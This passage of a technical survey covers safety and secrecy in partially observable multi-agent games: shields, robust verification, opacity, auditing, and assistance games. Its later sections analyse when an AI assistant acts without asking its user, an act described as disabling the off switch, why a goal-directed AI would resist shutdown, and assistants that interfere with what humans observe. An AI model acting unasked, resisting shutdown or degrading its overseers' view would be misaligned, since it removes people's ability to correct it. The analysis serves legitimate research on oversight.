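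Belardinelli and colleagues instead require every agent to see every action. Two histories that an agent cannot tell apart must then contain the same actions, so they can differ only in how they began. The agent's uncertainty therefore does not grow as play continues. For the version of ATL they use, checking takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does with perfect information. *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2020) proves that strategy logic is decidable under the same condition.

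Poker and bridge fit this condition because the deal is hidden but every later move is visible. The machine does not fit it, even if a display shows both votes, because a breakdown is in effect a hidden move by chance, and a new one can happen at any step.

### Separating safety from reward

*Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of restriction. An agent with partial information faces an opponent who sees everything. The agent should earn as much reward as possible without ever entering the hazard, whatever the opponent does, and no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

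In their main example, a delivery drone must visit two places while staying within range of a balloon and not colliding with it. The drone does not know its own location but sees exactly where the balloon is relative to itself. Carr and colleagues divide the world state into features and make two assumptions:

- *Reward separability*: the reward and the noisy observations depend only on features that the opponent cannot affect. For the drone, this is its own location.
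- *Safety separability*: the hazard depends only on features that the agent observes fully. For the drone, this is the balloon's relative position.

The method then has four steps.

1. Remove the hidden features. The result is a game with full information, which contains everything relevant to the hazard.
2. Solve this game for a permissive policy, which lists all safe actions in each state instead of choosing one.
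3. Delete all other actions from the original game.
4. Remove the opponent's features. The result is a POMDP, and an ordinary solver looks for the policy with the highest reward.

The first step works only if changes in the safety features do not depend on the hidden features. For example, if a wall the drone cannot see might block its movement, the same action can lead to different positions relative to the balloon.

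The safety game had at most 48 states in the drone tests and took less than a second to solve. The POMDP took up almost all the computing time. On a 15 × 15 grid, it had 37,065 states and took about 14 minutes. For comparison, Carr and colleagues tested a model that included the opponent, with its policy fixed to random moves, and had no safety restrictions. This model had 503,930 states and took almost two hours. On a 25 × 25 grid, their method took 51 minutes, while the comparison model exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours.

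They also modelled a small robot that collects rock samples and must recharge every five steps at whichever of two stations an opponent has activated. The robot cannot see which rocks are valuable, but it knows its location, its charge and which station is active. Solving this problem took 1.44 seconds. When the robot is next to the active station with one unit of charge left, the permissive policy allows only the move back to that station.

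The safety guarantee follows from deleting the unsafe actions. Carr and colleagues also claim that the final policy earns the highest reward of any safe policy, but this does not follow in general. Once the drone has to stay near the balloon, the balloon determines where the drone can go. An adversarial balloon can keep the drone from ever reaching the delivery site by staying away from the site. The reward then depends on the opponent, even though the opponent cannot change the drone's location directly.

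The method also cannot handle the machine, because the hazard depends on the machine's hidden condition. It suits problems where the agent sees the danger clearly but is uncertain about how to earn the reward.

### Shields

Carr and colleagues' permissive policy is a shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a shield as a device that prevents an agent from taking unsafe actions during and after learning. The agent can use any learning method, because its safety does not depend on what it has learned.

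If the hazard depends on hidden facts, the shield can track the set of world states that are still possible. For λ = 0, their probabilities do not matter. With a single operator, the shield allows both run and stop after a halt, because the machine is then known to be sound. After a run, the shield allows only stop, because the machine may be broken whatever the sensor shows.

When the machine may be broken, a central shield that controls both agents' votes would allow any pair of votes with at least one stop, which is three of the four pairs. But if the agents cannot communicate, each needs its own list of allowed votes, and every combination from the two lists must be safe. If both lists contained run, both agents might choose it, so one agent, say agent 1, must always vote stop. This excludes the pair in which agent 1 votes run and agent 2 votes stop, although that pair is safe. *Contract-Based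 Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loss of safe choices for an existing method of dividing a central shield into local ones.

The agents must also know which lists apply. Without the lamp, agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 has just halted the machine, so it must vote "stop" after each of its own "run" votes. With the lamp, agent 1 can vote "run" again whenever the machine has halted.

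A central shield avoids these problems but requires much more computation as the number of agents grows. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) instead uses several shields, each responsible for part of the state space. Agents join and leave shields as they move between these parts, and a coordination step makes the shields' decisions compatible. Other methods let nearby agents exchange their planned movements, which requires immediate communication.

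*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) constructs shields for agents that cannot communicate. The designer describes which world states are safe at each stage. A program turns this description into a central shield, and then into one local shield per agent. Each local shield tracks the situations compatible with its agent's observations and allows an action only if it is permitted for that agent in all of them.

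In Yang and Yoshida's first example, two agents on a small grid see nothing, and each must reach a target without colliding with the other. A shield based only on the latest observation cannot work, because that observation never changes. Their shield instead counts steps and guides the agents through a fixed sequence of safe positions. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision is 0, whatever policies the agents use within the shield.

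They then tested agents that moved at random within their shields. These are the results for the less restrictive of two shields on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles:

| Agents | How far each sees | Collision | Shield has no action to offer | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | nothing nearby | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
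| 3, no shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

In up to 41% of runs, the shield could not offer an action it could guarantee was safe, a failure that the perfect collision figures do not reflect. A real robot would still have to act. A safe joint action always existed, because in this game all the agents can safely stay where they are. The agents' separate lists failed to provide one because an agent that cannot tell which of several situations it is in needs an action that is on its list in all of them. The more restrictive shield never failed in these tests, but it often kept the agents in place, and they all reached their targets in at most about 5% of runs.

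### When the probabilities are wrong

A proof of safety applies to a model, and the real system may differ from it. Transition probabilities are a likely source of error because modellers usually estimate them from data. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether claims in probabilistic ATL hold for a whole range of probabilities when agents have partial information and a fixed amount of memory.

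They consider three kinds of error. In the simplest, each transition probability may differ from its estimate by up to ε. In the other two, the probabilities depend on shared unknown quantities, so several can change together. The number of unknowns is fixed in advance in one of these and unlimited in the other.

| Possible error | Checking a probability bound for all strategies | Checking what a group can guarantee |
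|---|---|---|
| up to ε in each probability | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| a fixed number of shared unknowns | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| any number of shared unknowns | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP. The classes in the last row concern formulas about real numbers, and Σ₃ℝ allows the formula to alternate between "there is" and "for all" twice. The middle column assumes that the agents see the state. In the first two rows of the last column, the group must use deterministic strategies. All these results are upper bounds, and Berthon and colleagues have not shown that the problems are this hard. They also report no tests on real systems.

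In one example, two companies share a river, and each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The water quality is low, normal or high. If it is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. One company can therefore guarantee high quality at the next step with probability 0.5. If the estimated probabilities may be wrong by 0.05, it can guarantee only 0.45. If both companies treat their water, the same error lowers the guarantee from 1 to 0.95.

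A guarantee can be stronger if the model captures how errors in its probabilities change together. Suppose the probability of moving from normal to high quality is 0.5 + x when one company treats its water, and the probability of then staying high is 0.75 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.25. The probability of high quality after two steps is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is never below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the worst case would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

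Berthon and colleagues describe a robust strategy as one that works despite such errors, but their formal definition only requires the claim to be true for each possible set of probabilities, so the strategy can differ between sets. This is like the tank, where each state has a safe action but no action is safe in both. Suppose action a succeeds with probability p and action b with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. For every p, one of the actions succeeds with probability at least 0.5. But an agent that does not know p and always chooses a may succeed only 10% of the time.

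*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example with a reward of 300 for success, and treats the unknown probabilities as the choices of an opponent called nature. The agent can guarantee an average of only 30 if nature chooses p after seeing the agent's action, but it can guarantee 150 by tossing a coin between a and b if nature has to choose first.

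A guarantee can also depend on whether an error stays the same over time. A drone with a dented blade drifts with an unknown but fixed probability, while the effect of wind can change at every step. For a common type of model with full information, the best guaranteed reward is the same in both cases. Bovy and colleagues give an example with partial information where the guarantee is 66⅔ if the unknown probabilities are fixed and 65½ if they can change. A robustness claim should therefore specify the range of errors, whether they can change, and what the agent knows about them when it chooses its policy.

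Even a small error in the transition probabilities can defeat a guarantee that is meant to hold forever. In the machine example, alternating between run and stop is safe whatever the probability of a breakdown, because stopping always repairs the machine. But if any transition probability may be wrong by 0.05, a repair can fail 5% of the time. Each run after a repair then has up to a 5% chance of using a broken machine, and over 20 such runs the chance of this happening at least once can reach 64%.

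This kind of robustness covers only wrong transition probabilities in a model that is otherwise correct. Berthon and colleagues do not vary what each agent observes in each state, so sensor errors count only if the modeller includes them in the world state. Varying the probabilities also does not account for a state or action missing from the model. For example, agent 1's alternating votes are safe against every policy that agent 2 could follow in the model, but there agent 2 can only vote run or vote stop. The proof does not apply if agent 2 can also restart the machine by hand.

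## Secrecy: what an observer can work out

Some safety requirements concern what an observer can infer, regardless of which states the system enters. A hospital may need to keep a patient's data from other organisations, and a voting system must not reveal who cast which vote.

Suppose an outsider watches the machine from the running example. The machine starts sound, and both agents first vote to run it. Each agent then votes to stop it if its own sensor gives an alarm, and one stop vote halts the machine. The outsider knows these policies but sees only whether the machine ran after the second vote.

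| Agent 1's reading | Agent 2's reading | Probability | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.58 | ran |
| clear | alarm | 0.16 | halted |
| alarm | clear | 0.16 | halted |
| alarm | alarm | 0.10 | halted |

If the machine ran, agent 1 must have had a clear reading. If it halted, the probability that agent 1 had an alarm rises from 0.26 to 0.26/0.42, or about 0.62.

### Opacity, anonymity and non-interference

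A secret is opaque if, whenever it holds, the observer considers it possible that it does not. Mullins (2013) gives the formal version. Let φ be the set of runs in which the secret holds, and let O map each run to everything the observer perceives during it. O⁻¹(o) is then the set of runs that produce the observation o, and φ is opaque if

O⁻¹(o) ⊄ φ for every observation o.

In a POSG, the observation function gives what the observer perceives at each step, and O joins these observations into a sequence. In the machine example, three of the four cases produce "halted", and agent 1 had a clear reading in one of them, so the secret "agent 1 had an alarm" is opaque. The opposite secret, "agent 1 had a clear reading", is not opaque, because it holds in every run that produces "ran".

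Anonymity hides who performed an action. Halpern and O'Neill call an action by agent i minimally anonymous with respect to agent j if j never knows that i performs it. It is totally anonymous if, whenever i performs it, any agent other than j might have done so for all j knows. Agent 1's stop vote is totally anonymous with respect to the outsider, since agent 2 could have halted the machine. But if agent 2 voted run and sees the lamp light, it knows that agent 1 voted stop. Halpern and O'Neill compare this to a student with only one roommate, who cannot leave dirty dishes anonymously.

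With the right observation function, a group can reveal one fact and hide another. In David Chaum's dining cryptographers problem, three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner. They want to know whether the payer was one of them or an outside agency, without revealing which one if it was one of them. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees match, except that a payer announces the opposite. The number of "don't match" announcements is odd exactly when one of the three paid. If one did, neither of the other two can tell who it was, because each cannot see the coin that the others share, and heads would point to a different payer than tails.

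Non-interference is much stricter. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes the original version, in which commands from users with high security clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. For systems with chance or free choices, a generalised version requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂ there is a third run with the high-level inputs of t₁ and everything that low-level users see in t₂. Here, agent 1's reading is the high-level input and the outsider is the low-level user. If agent 1 has an alarm in t₁ and the machine runs in t₂, the third run would need both, and no run has both. The machine therefore violates non-interference, as it must if an alarm is to affect whether it runs.

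In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill define a similarly strong requirement, total secrecy, under which the observer can never rule out any possible state of the other agent. They consider it too strong for almost any system, partly because an observer with a clock can rule out states that occur only at other times. They therefore also define secrecy for a chosen part of an agent's state.

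### Why one run is not enough

One can check the requirement that the machine never operates while broken by examining each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements trace properties. A limit on the probability of an accident concerns all the runs together, but one can still label each run as safe or unsafe and add up the probabilities of the unsafe ones.

Opacity does not allow even this labelling. Suppose agent 1 gets an alarm, agent 2 gets a clear reading, and the machine halts. If agent 2 votes to stop whenever it gets an alarm, the outsider cannot be sure that agent 1 had one. If agent 2 always votes to run, the outsider can infer from the same events that agent 1 had an alarm. Whether the run exposes agent 1 therefore depends on which other runs are possible, and cannot be determined from this run alone.

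Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by its full set of runs. Opacity, anonymity and non-interference are all hyperproperties.

Restricting a system can therefore make it less secret. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit has fewer possible behaviours, but it reveals the secret. The shields described earlier remove actions, which cannot introduce a new way to reach a hazard but can break opacity. For example, if a shield forbade agent 2 from voting stop, every halt would reveal that agent 1 had an alarm.

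An agent can do the same damage deliberately. *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) considers systems in which whoever makes the free choices may cooperate with the observer to break opacity. Agent 2 could help the outsider this way without sending any message, by always voting run.

Ordinary temporal logics cannot express such requirements directly, because their formulas describe one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, therefore introduce HyperLTL, which can refer to several runs at once. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) notes that it can express opacity for any secret that ordinary linear-time logic can describe. In simplified notation, the formula is

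∀π ∃π′ (secret(π) → ¬secret(π′) and π looks the same as π′).

This means that every run π in which the secret holds looks the same to the observer as some run π′ in which it does not hold.

A HyperLTL formula can also permit a particular leak. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether a password is correct, so Clarkson and colleagues write a formula that allows this but forbids any other leak. They also warn that the right policy depends on what the observer can perceive. If a program counts down from a secret number to zero, its output is always the same, but anyone who can time it can estimate the number.

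Clarkson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula on a finite system. Their prototype takes time exponential in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which they call impractical for real programs. HyperLTL also cannot express every hyperproperty. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), HyperLTL and the temporal logic of knowledge can each express requirements that the other cannot.

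### How much the outsider learns

Opacity does not distinguish between an observer who is 62% sure of a secret and one who is 99% sure. Halpern and O'Neill imagine a system of 102 agents in which the observer assigns a probability of 0.99 to one agent having performed an action and 0.0001 to each of 100 others. The action is still totally anonymous by definition, but this gives the agent who performed it little protection.

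They therefore also define α-anonymity, which requires the observer to assign the true actor a probability below α. One person can still be far more likely than the rest. If the observer assigns 0.1 to Bob and 0.0009 to each of 1,000 others, Bob has 0.11-anonymity but is over 100 times as likely as anyone else to be the actor. A stronger definition requires the observer to assign everyone in a given group the same probability. The machine's two agents meet this definition, since after a halt the outsider assigns each a 0.62 probability of having voted stop. They do not have 0.5-anonymity, because 0.62 is above 0.5.

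Under Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy, observing must not change the observer's probabilities. The machine fails this test, and there are several ways to measure by how much. *Quantifying Opacity* (Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas, 2013) measures both the probability of a leak and the uncertainty that remains. Bryans, Koutny and Mu (2013) propose four quantitative variants of opacity.

Such measures can disagree. Suppose the team switches to the rule that halting takes two stop votes, and each agent still votes stop at its own alarm. A halt now proves that both agents had alarms, while a run lowers the probability that agent 1 had one to 0.18. These are the results for the secret "agent 1 had an alarm":

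| Measure | One stop vote halts | Halting takes two stop votes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the secret opaque? | yes | no |
| Probability that the outsider becomes certain of the secret | 0 | 0.10 |
| Highest probability the outsider can assign to the secret | 0.62 | 1 |
| Probability that the outsider's best guess about agent 1's reading is right (0.74 without watching) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average uncertainty removed, out of 0.83 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.22 bits |

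*Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* calls the measure in the second row probabilistic disclosure. The fourth row is the basis of min-entropy leakage, which Clarkson and colleagues discuss among other measures and which concerns an attacker who gets a single guess. The last row uses Shannon's entropy. The one-vote rule protects agent 1 better if only proof of an alarm would harm it. If suspicion would also harm it, the two-vote rule may be better, because it removes only about half as much uncertainty on average.

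### Degrees of observability

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of this kind to a logic that can also express what agents can achieve. Its model has world states, joint actions and a transition distribution, as in a POSG, but no rewards. Labels mark which facts are true in each state. Each agent has a deterministic observation function that sets what it perceives of the joint action and the state.

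The logic adds two expressions for a statement Φ about a run:

- ⊙ᵢΦ means that no run in which Φ is true looks the same to agent i as a run in which Φ is false.
- Dᵢ(Φ), the degree of observability, is the probability that Φ is true and that no run without Φ looks the same to agent i, divided by the probability that Φ is true.

If Φ is opaque to agent i, the degree of observability is 0. If ⊙ᵢΦ holds and Φ has a positive probability, the degree is 1. In Mu and colleagues' example, agent 1 sends a message that agent 2 tries to copy. Agent 2 succeeds with a probability of 0.2, and agent 1 gets a warning in half of these thefts. Without a warning, agent 1 cannot distinguish a theft from a failed attempt. The degree of observability of a theft is therefore 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

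One of their formulas combines the measure with strategies:

∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ (P(Ψ) ≥ 0.9 → D₁(Ψ) ≤ 0.1)

The formula means that, whatever strategy agent 1 uses, the others have strategies such that, if Ψ has a probability of at least 0.9, agent 1 can be certain of Ψ in at most a tenth of the cases where it occurs. The others can satisfy this trivially by keeping the probability of Ψ below 0.9. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would require them to bring Ψ about in secret.

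The definition also leaves out what an observer can infer from the agents' strategies. It compares each run with all the runs that the transitions allow, even those that the strategies rule out. When the machine runs, the outsider knows that agent 1 had a clear reading, because agent 1 would otherwise have voted stop. But the model also contains runs in which agent 1 ignores an alarm, so the degree of observability of a clear reading is 0. If the modeller builds the agents' policies into the model, the degree becomes 0.58/0.74, about 0.78.

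Even then, the degree for "agent 1 had an alarm" is 0 under the one-vote rule, because the measure counts only runs that reveal the secret with certainty. It misses the outsider's shift from 0.26 to 0.62. A modeller who cares about such shifts also needs one of the other measures.

No algorithm can check every formula of this logic, even for a single agent. Mu and colleagues prove that checking becomes possible if strategies are memoryless, meaning that they depend only on the current observation. The policy "vote stop at an alarm" is memoryless. Their algorithm may need memory that is triply exponential in the length of the formula and doubly exponential in the size of the system.

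### Training agents with hyperproperties

A hyperproperty can also serve as a training goal. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of agents with partial observation to satisfy HyperLTL formulas. In one example, a firefighting drone and a medical drone must stay close together until the firefighting drone reaches a certain place. The formula can require this for every pair of routes the drones might take (∀∀), or it can require only that the medical drone has a suitable route for each route of the firefighting drone (∀∃), which lets the medical drone adapt.

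The method, HyPOLE, has three main steps:

1. It replaces "there is a suitable route" with a function that computes the second agent's behaviour from the first agent's.
2. It turns the formula into a score for how well the agents are satisfying it, and uses this score as the reward.
3. It trains the agents together, with access to information that they will not have later. A neural network learns to predict the other agents' behaviour from one agent's own observations, so that each agent can afterwards act alone.

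Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested HyPOLE on nine scenarios from SMAC, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. They also used five from MessySMAC, which adds noisy observations and random starting positions, and four firefighting scenarios. They compared it with the same learning algorithms using standard hand-designed rewards. These are some of the largest differences in the median share of battles won:

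| Scenario | Learning algorithm | Standard reward | HyPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, "corridor" | QMIX | under 5% | about 60% |
| MessySMAC, "8m" | QMIX, QTRAN | 0% | up to 25% |
| MessySMAC, "MMM" | VDN | under 10% | up to about 35% |

In another scenario, "5m_vs_6m", HyPOLE did only as well as the standard rewards. Its success also depends on the formula. The one for "corridor" specifies that agents should hold a narrow passage and attack from there, so part of the gain probably comes from this tactical advice. When the researchers removed the part of another formula that encourages shooting, the team almost never won.

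The comparison between ∀∀ and ∀∃ is better evidence for the value of hyperproperties, because the tactic stays the same. In one firefighting scenario, the ∀∃ version converged after 500,000 training steps and the ∀∀ version after 800,000. The ∀∃ version also did better in the "MMM" battles, where a medical unit has to follow the others.

These formulas relate the behaviour of different agents in the same battle, so none of them concerns secrecy. Opacity compares what happened with another run that could have happened instead. HyPOLE's optimality proof also assumes that the most likely run, given an agent's observations, is the one that occurred. A secrecy requirement is meant to prevent an observer from making this inference, so the proof does not carry over directly.

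### Secrecy and oversight

Hiding information from other agents can also hide it from an auditor. Suppose agent 2's readings are a user's private data, and an auditor must find out whether agent 2 ignores its alarms and always votes run. The one-vote rule applies, agent 1 heeds its alarms, and each trial starts with a sound machine and consists of two votes, as before.

If the auditor sees only what the outsider sees, no single trial can prove misconduct. The machine runs at the second vote in 58% of trials if agent 2 heeds its alarms and in 74% if it ignores them. The auditor needs about 90 trials to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way. An auditor who sees agent 2's readings and votes can catch it the first time it ignores an alarm. This happens within ten trials with 95% probability, and the auditor never accuses an innocent agent.

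If the outsider and the auditor have the same observation function, no possible fact can be both opaque to the outsider and always visible to the auditor. But a POSG can give each observer its own function, so the auditor can see the readings while the outsider sees only the machine.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, study a problem with two such observers. A control station must know when a robot has reached an area with radio reception, but an intruder must not know that the station knows. The station has sensors at bridges and red checkpoints, and the intruder has sensors at bridges and blue checkpoints. The shortest route crosses one bridge, and both observers can work out from this that the robot has arrived. A longer route passes three checkpoints as well as one bridge. The station can still work out that the robot has arrived, but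 the intruder cannot distinguish this route from one that would have left the station unsure.

Secrecy forces the robot to take a detour and makes the system harder to check. Cui and colleagues' general algorithm takes doubly exponential time because it must track what one observer can infer about the other's knowledge. They reduce this to singly exponential time for some types of requirement.

An auditor with better information also creates new ways for the secret to leak. Anyone who gains access to the auditor's records can read the user's data. The auditor's actions can reveal it too. If the auditor visibly shuts down the machine whenever agent 2 ignores an alarm, an outsider who sees a shutdown learns that agent 2 had an alarm. A proof of secrecy therefore has to include the auditor as an agent whose actions others can observe.

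The designer can limit these risks by showing the auditor only what it needs, as with the password checker. For example, a warning light could come on whenever agent 2 votes run after an alarm. The auditor would still catch an agent that ignores its alarms just as quickly. If agent 2 heeds its alarms, the light stays off whatever the readings are, so the light does not reveal them. The light must receive the readings directly from the sensor, because agent 2 could misreport them. It also detects only the misconduct that the designer anticipated, so it would never come on if agent 2 sabotaged production by voting stop after clear readings.

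## Shared goals with unequal information: humans and AI assistants

Unequal information can affect safety even when neither agent wants to mislead the other. An AI assistant whose only aim is to get its user what she wants may still act without asking her, or keep something from her, because each knows things the other does not.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define the partially observable version as a Dec-POMDP with two agents:

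⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

The superscripts H and A stand for the human and the assistant, and γ is the discount factor. The new entry is Θ, the set of possible values of a reward parameter θ. Chance draws θ together with the first world state, and θ then stays fixed. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) depends on θ, which only the human observes.

The parameter resembles the private goals described earlier, except that the assistant earns the same reward as the human. The assistant therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, and it can treat her choices as evidence. For example, if she stops it from deleting a file, she probably wants to keep the file.

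In earlier studies of assistance games, both agents see the world state, and only the human's preferences are hidden. Emmons and colleagues point out that users often see little of what an assistant does. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can search the web and return only a summary.

### The off-switch game

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game to show when this reason disappears. The assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off. The action is worth u to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the assistant has only a belief about it.

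If the assistant waits, a rational human allows the action exactly when u is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as much as acting at once (E[u]) or switching off (0). Suppose u is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting is worth 2.4. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

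According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), this result assumes that the human and the assistant share their payoffs and interact only once, that the human is rational, and that asking her does not reduce the payoff. It also assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows, and the paper drops this last assumption.

### The File Deletion game

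In Garber and colleagues' version, the world state is drawn at random, and the human and the assistant each receive a private observation. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits, as before. Both know the rules and the probabilities, and the goal is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with probability 0.5 each, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the task, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. Only the assistant can tell which it is. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

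| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, allowing the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The expected payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

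Now suppose the human's policy stays the same, but the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The expected payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies.

The two plans differ only when the assistant has legacy code and the computer runs version 1.0. If the assistant asked in that case, the human would refuse the code even though it works, because she could not tell it from code that would crash her computer. The assistant therefore gets a better result by not asking her.

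This advantage requires the assistant to read the code correctly. If it identifies the type with probability q, its plan is worth (8q − 1)/4, which is above 1 only if q is above 5/8. An assistant that completely trusts a reading no better than a coin toss gets only 0.75.

Garber and colleagues describe acting without waiting as disabling the off switch, which in this example means running a file without asking for confirmation. Most people would find that much less alarming than an assistant disabling a real off switch, but the two are equivalent in their model.

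### Who should decide

The assistant's observations are redundant if they add nothing to what the human's observation already indicates about the state, that is, if P(s | oᴴ, oᴬ) = P(s | oᴴ). The definition for the human is the same with the roles reversed. Garber and colleagues prove two results:

- If the assistant's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits.
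- If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits.

In both cases the better-informed agent can decide alone, even if it does not know the whole state, because the other agent has no evidence that could correct a mistake. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, since the human knows everything the assistant knows about u. The second case includes an assistant that has learned the human's preferences completely and sees everything she sees. Such an assistant would lose nothing by never asking her.

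Neither agent's observations are redundant in the File Deletion game, but a single message can make the sender's observations redundant. If the assistant can tell the human which type of code it has, it can always wait, and she will allow the code exactly when it works. The expected payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the human instead tells the assistant her version number, the assistant can decide alone. The expected payoff is again 2, so payoffs alone give no reason to prefer either arrangement, but only the first leaves the human in control.

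### When better information reduces deference

These results suggest that an assistant will wait more often if the human learns more or the assistant learns less. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples to both. In a variant of the File Deletion game, three versions of the operating system are equally likely, and so are two types of code. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
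|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, allowing type A code is worth −0.5 on average and allowing type B code is worth −1, so she refuses both. If it is 2, she allows the code. The assistant's best policy is to wait with both types, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

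If she sees the full number, her best policy is to refuse the code on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. This is right for type B code, but she now refuses type A code on 1.0, where the code would help, and allows it on 1.1, where it does harm. Waiting with type A code is worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while running it without asking is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B, for an overall payoff of 4/3.

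Even if the assistant still waits every time, the human's extra information raises the payoff from 1 to 7/6. Acting unasked with type A code adds another 1/6.

In the example of a less-informed assistant, the assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the assistant's help is worth 2, 3 or 4, respectively, to a novice, but −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases acts unasked only when there are many bugs, which gives an expected payoff of 11/6. An assistant that cannot distinguish "some" from "many" acts unasked in both cases, which gives 5/3, because waiting in both would give only 3/2.

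Limited communication can also make an assistant wait less. Suppose the assistant sees one of three signals and the human sees one of four, all equally likely and independent. The action has these payoffs:

| Human's signal | Assistant sees X | Assistant sees Y | Assistant sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the assistant cannot send messages, it does best to wait every time. The human then allows the action only at signal 4, for a payoff of 60/12 = 5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it does best to use them to distinguish X from Y and to act unasked at Z. The payoff is then 79/12, about 6.58, compared with at most 6.5 if it sends messages but always waits. With three messages, it can report its signal exactly and always wait, for a payoff of about 6.92. The table adapts an example by Garber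 and colleagues, whose original payoffs produce a tie in the two-message case.

They also show that the assistant can wait less when the human can send fewer messages. In their example, an assistant that receives no message switches itself off whenever it doesn't wait. When the human can send one of two messages, the assistant waits more often but also acts unasked in a fifth of all cases. An assistant that waits less is therefore not necessarily avoiding shutdown.

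Although the optimal policies give the human the highest payoff by definition, Garber and colleagues argue that they can be worrying because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. A designer may then prefer an assistant that always asks, even though this lowers the payoff by 0.75 in the File Deletion game and by 1/6 in the variant with three versions.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't think about why the assistant is asking. In one example, giving her a more precise observation lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. With it, she refuses an action that looks bad on average, even though the assistant would have asked only when the action was good. An assistant that shares her goals would then prefer her to see less.

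### Interfering with what the human sees

Emmons and colleagues study assistants that can affect the human's observations. They first define when one signal is less informative than another. Let P(· | s) and P̂(· | s) be the distributions of two signals in state s. P̂ is at most as informative as P if there is a random function F such that, for every state s,

F(X) has distribution P̂(· | s) whenever X has distribution P(· | s).

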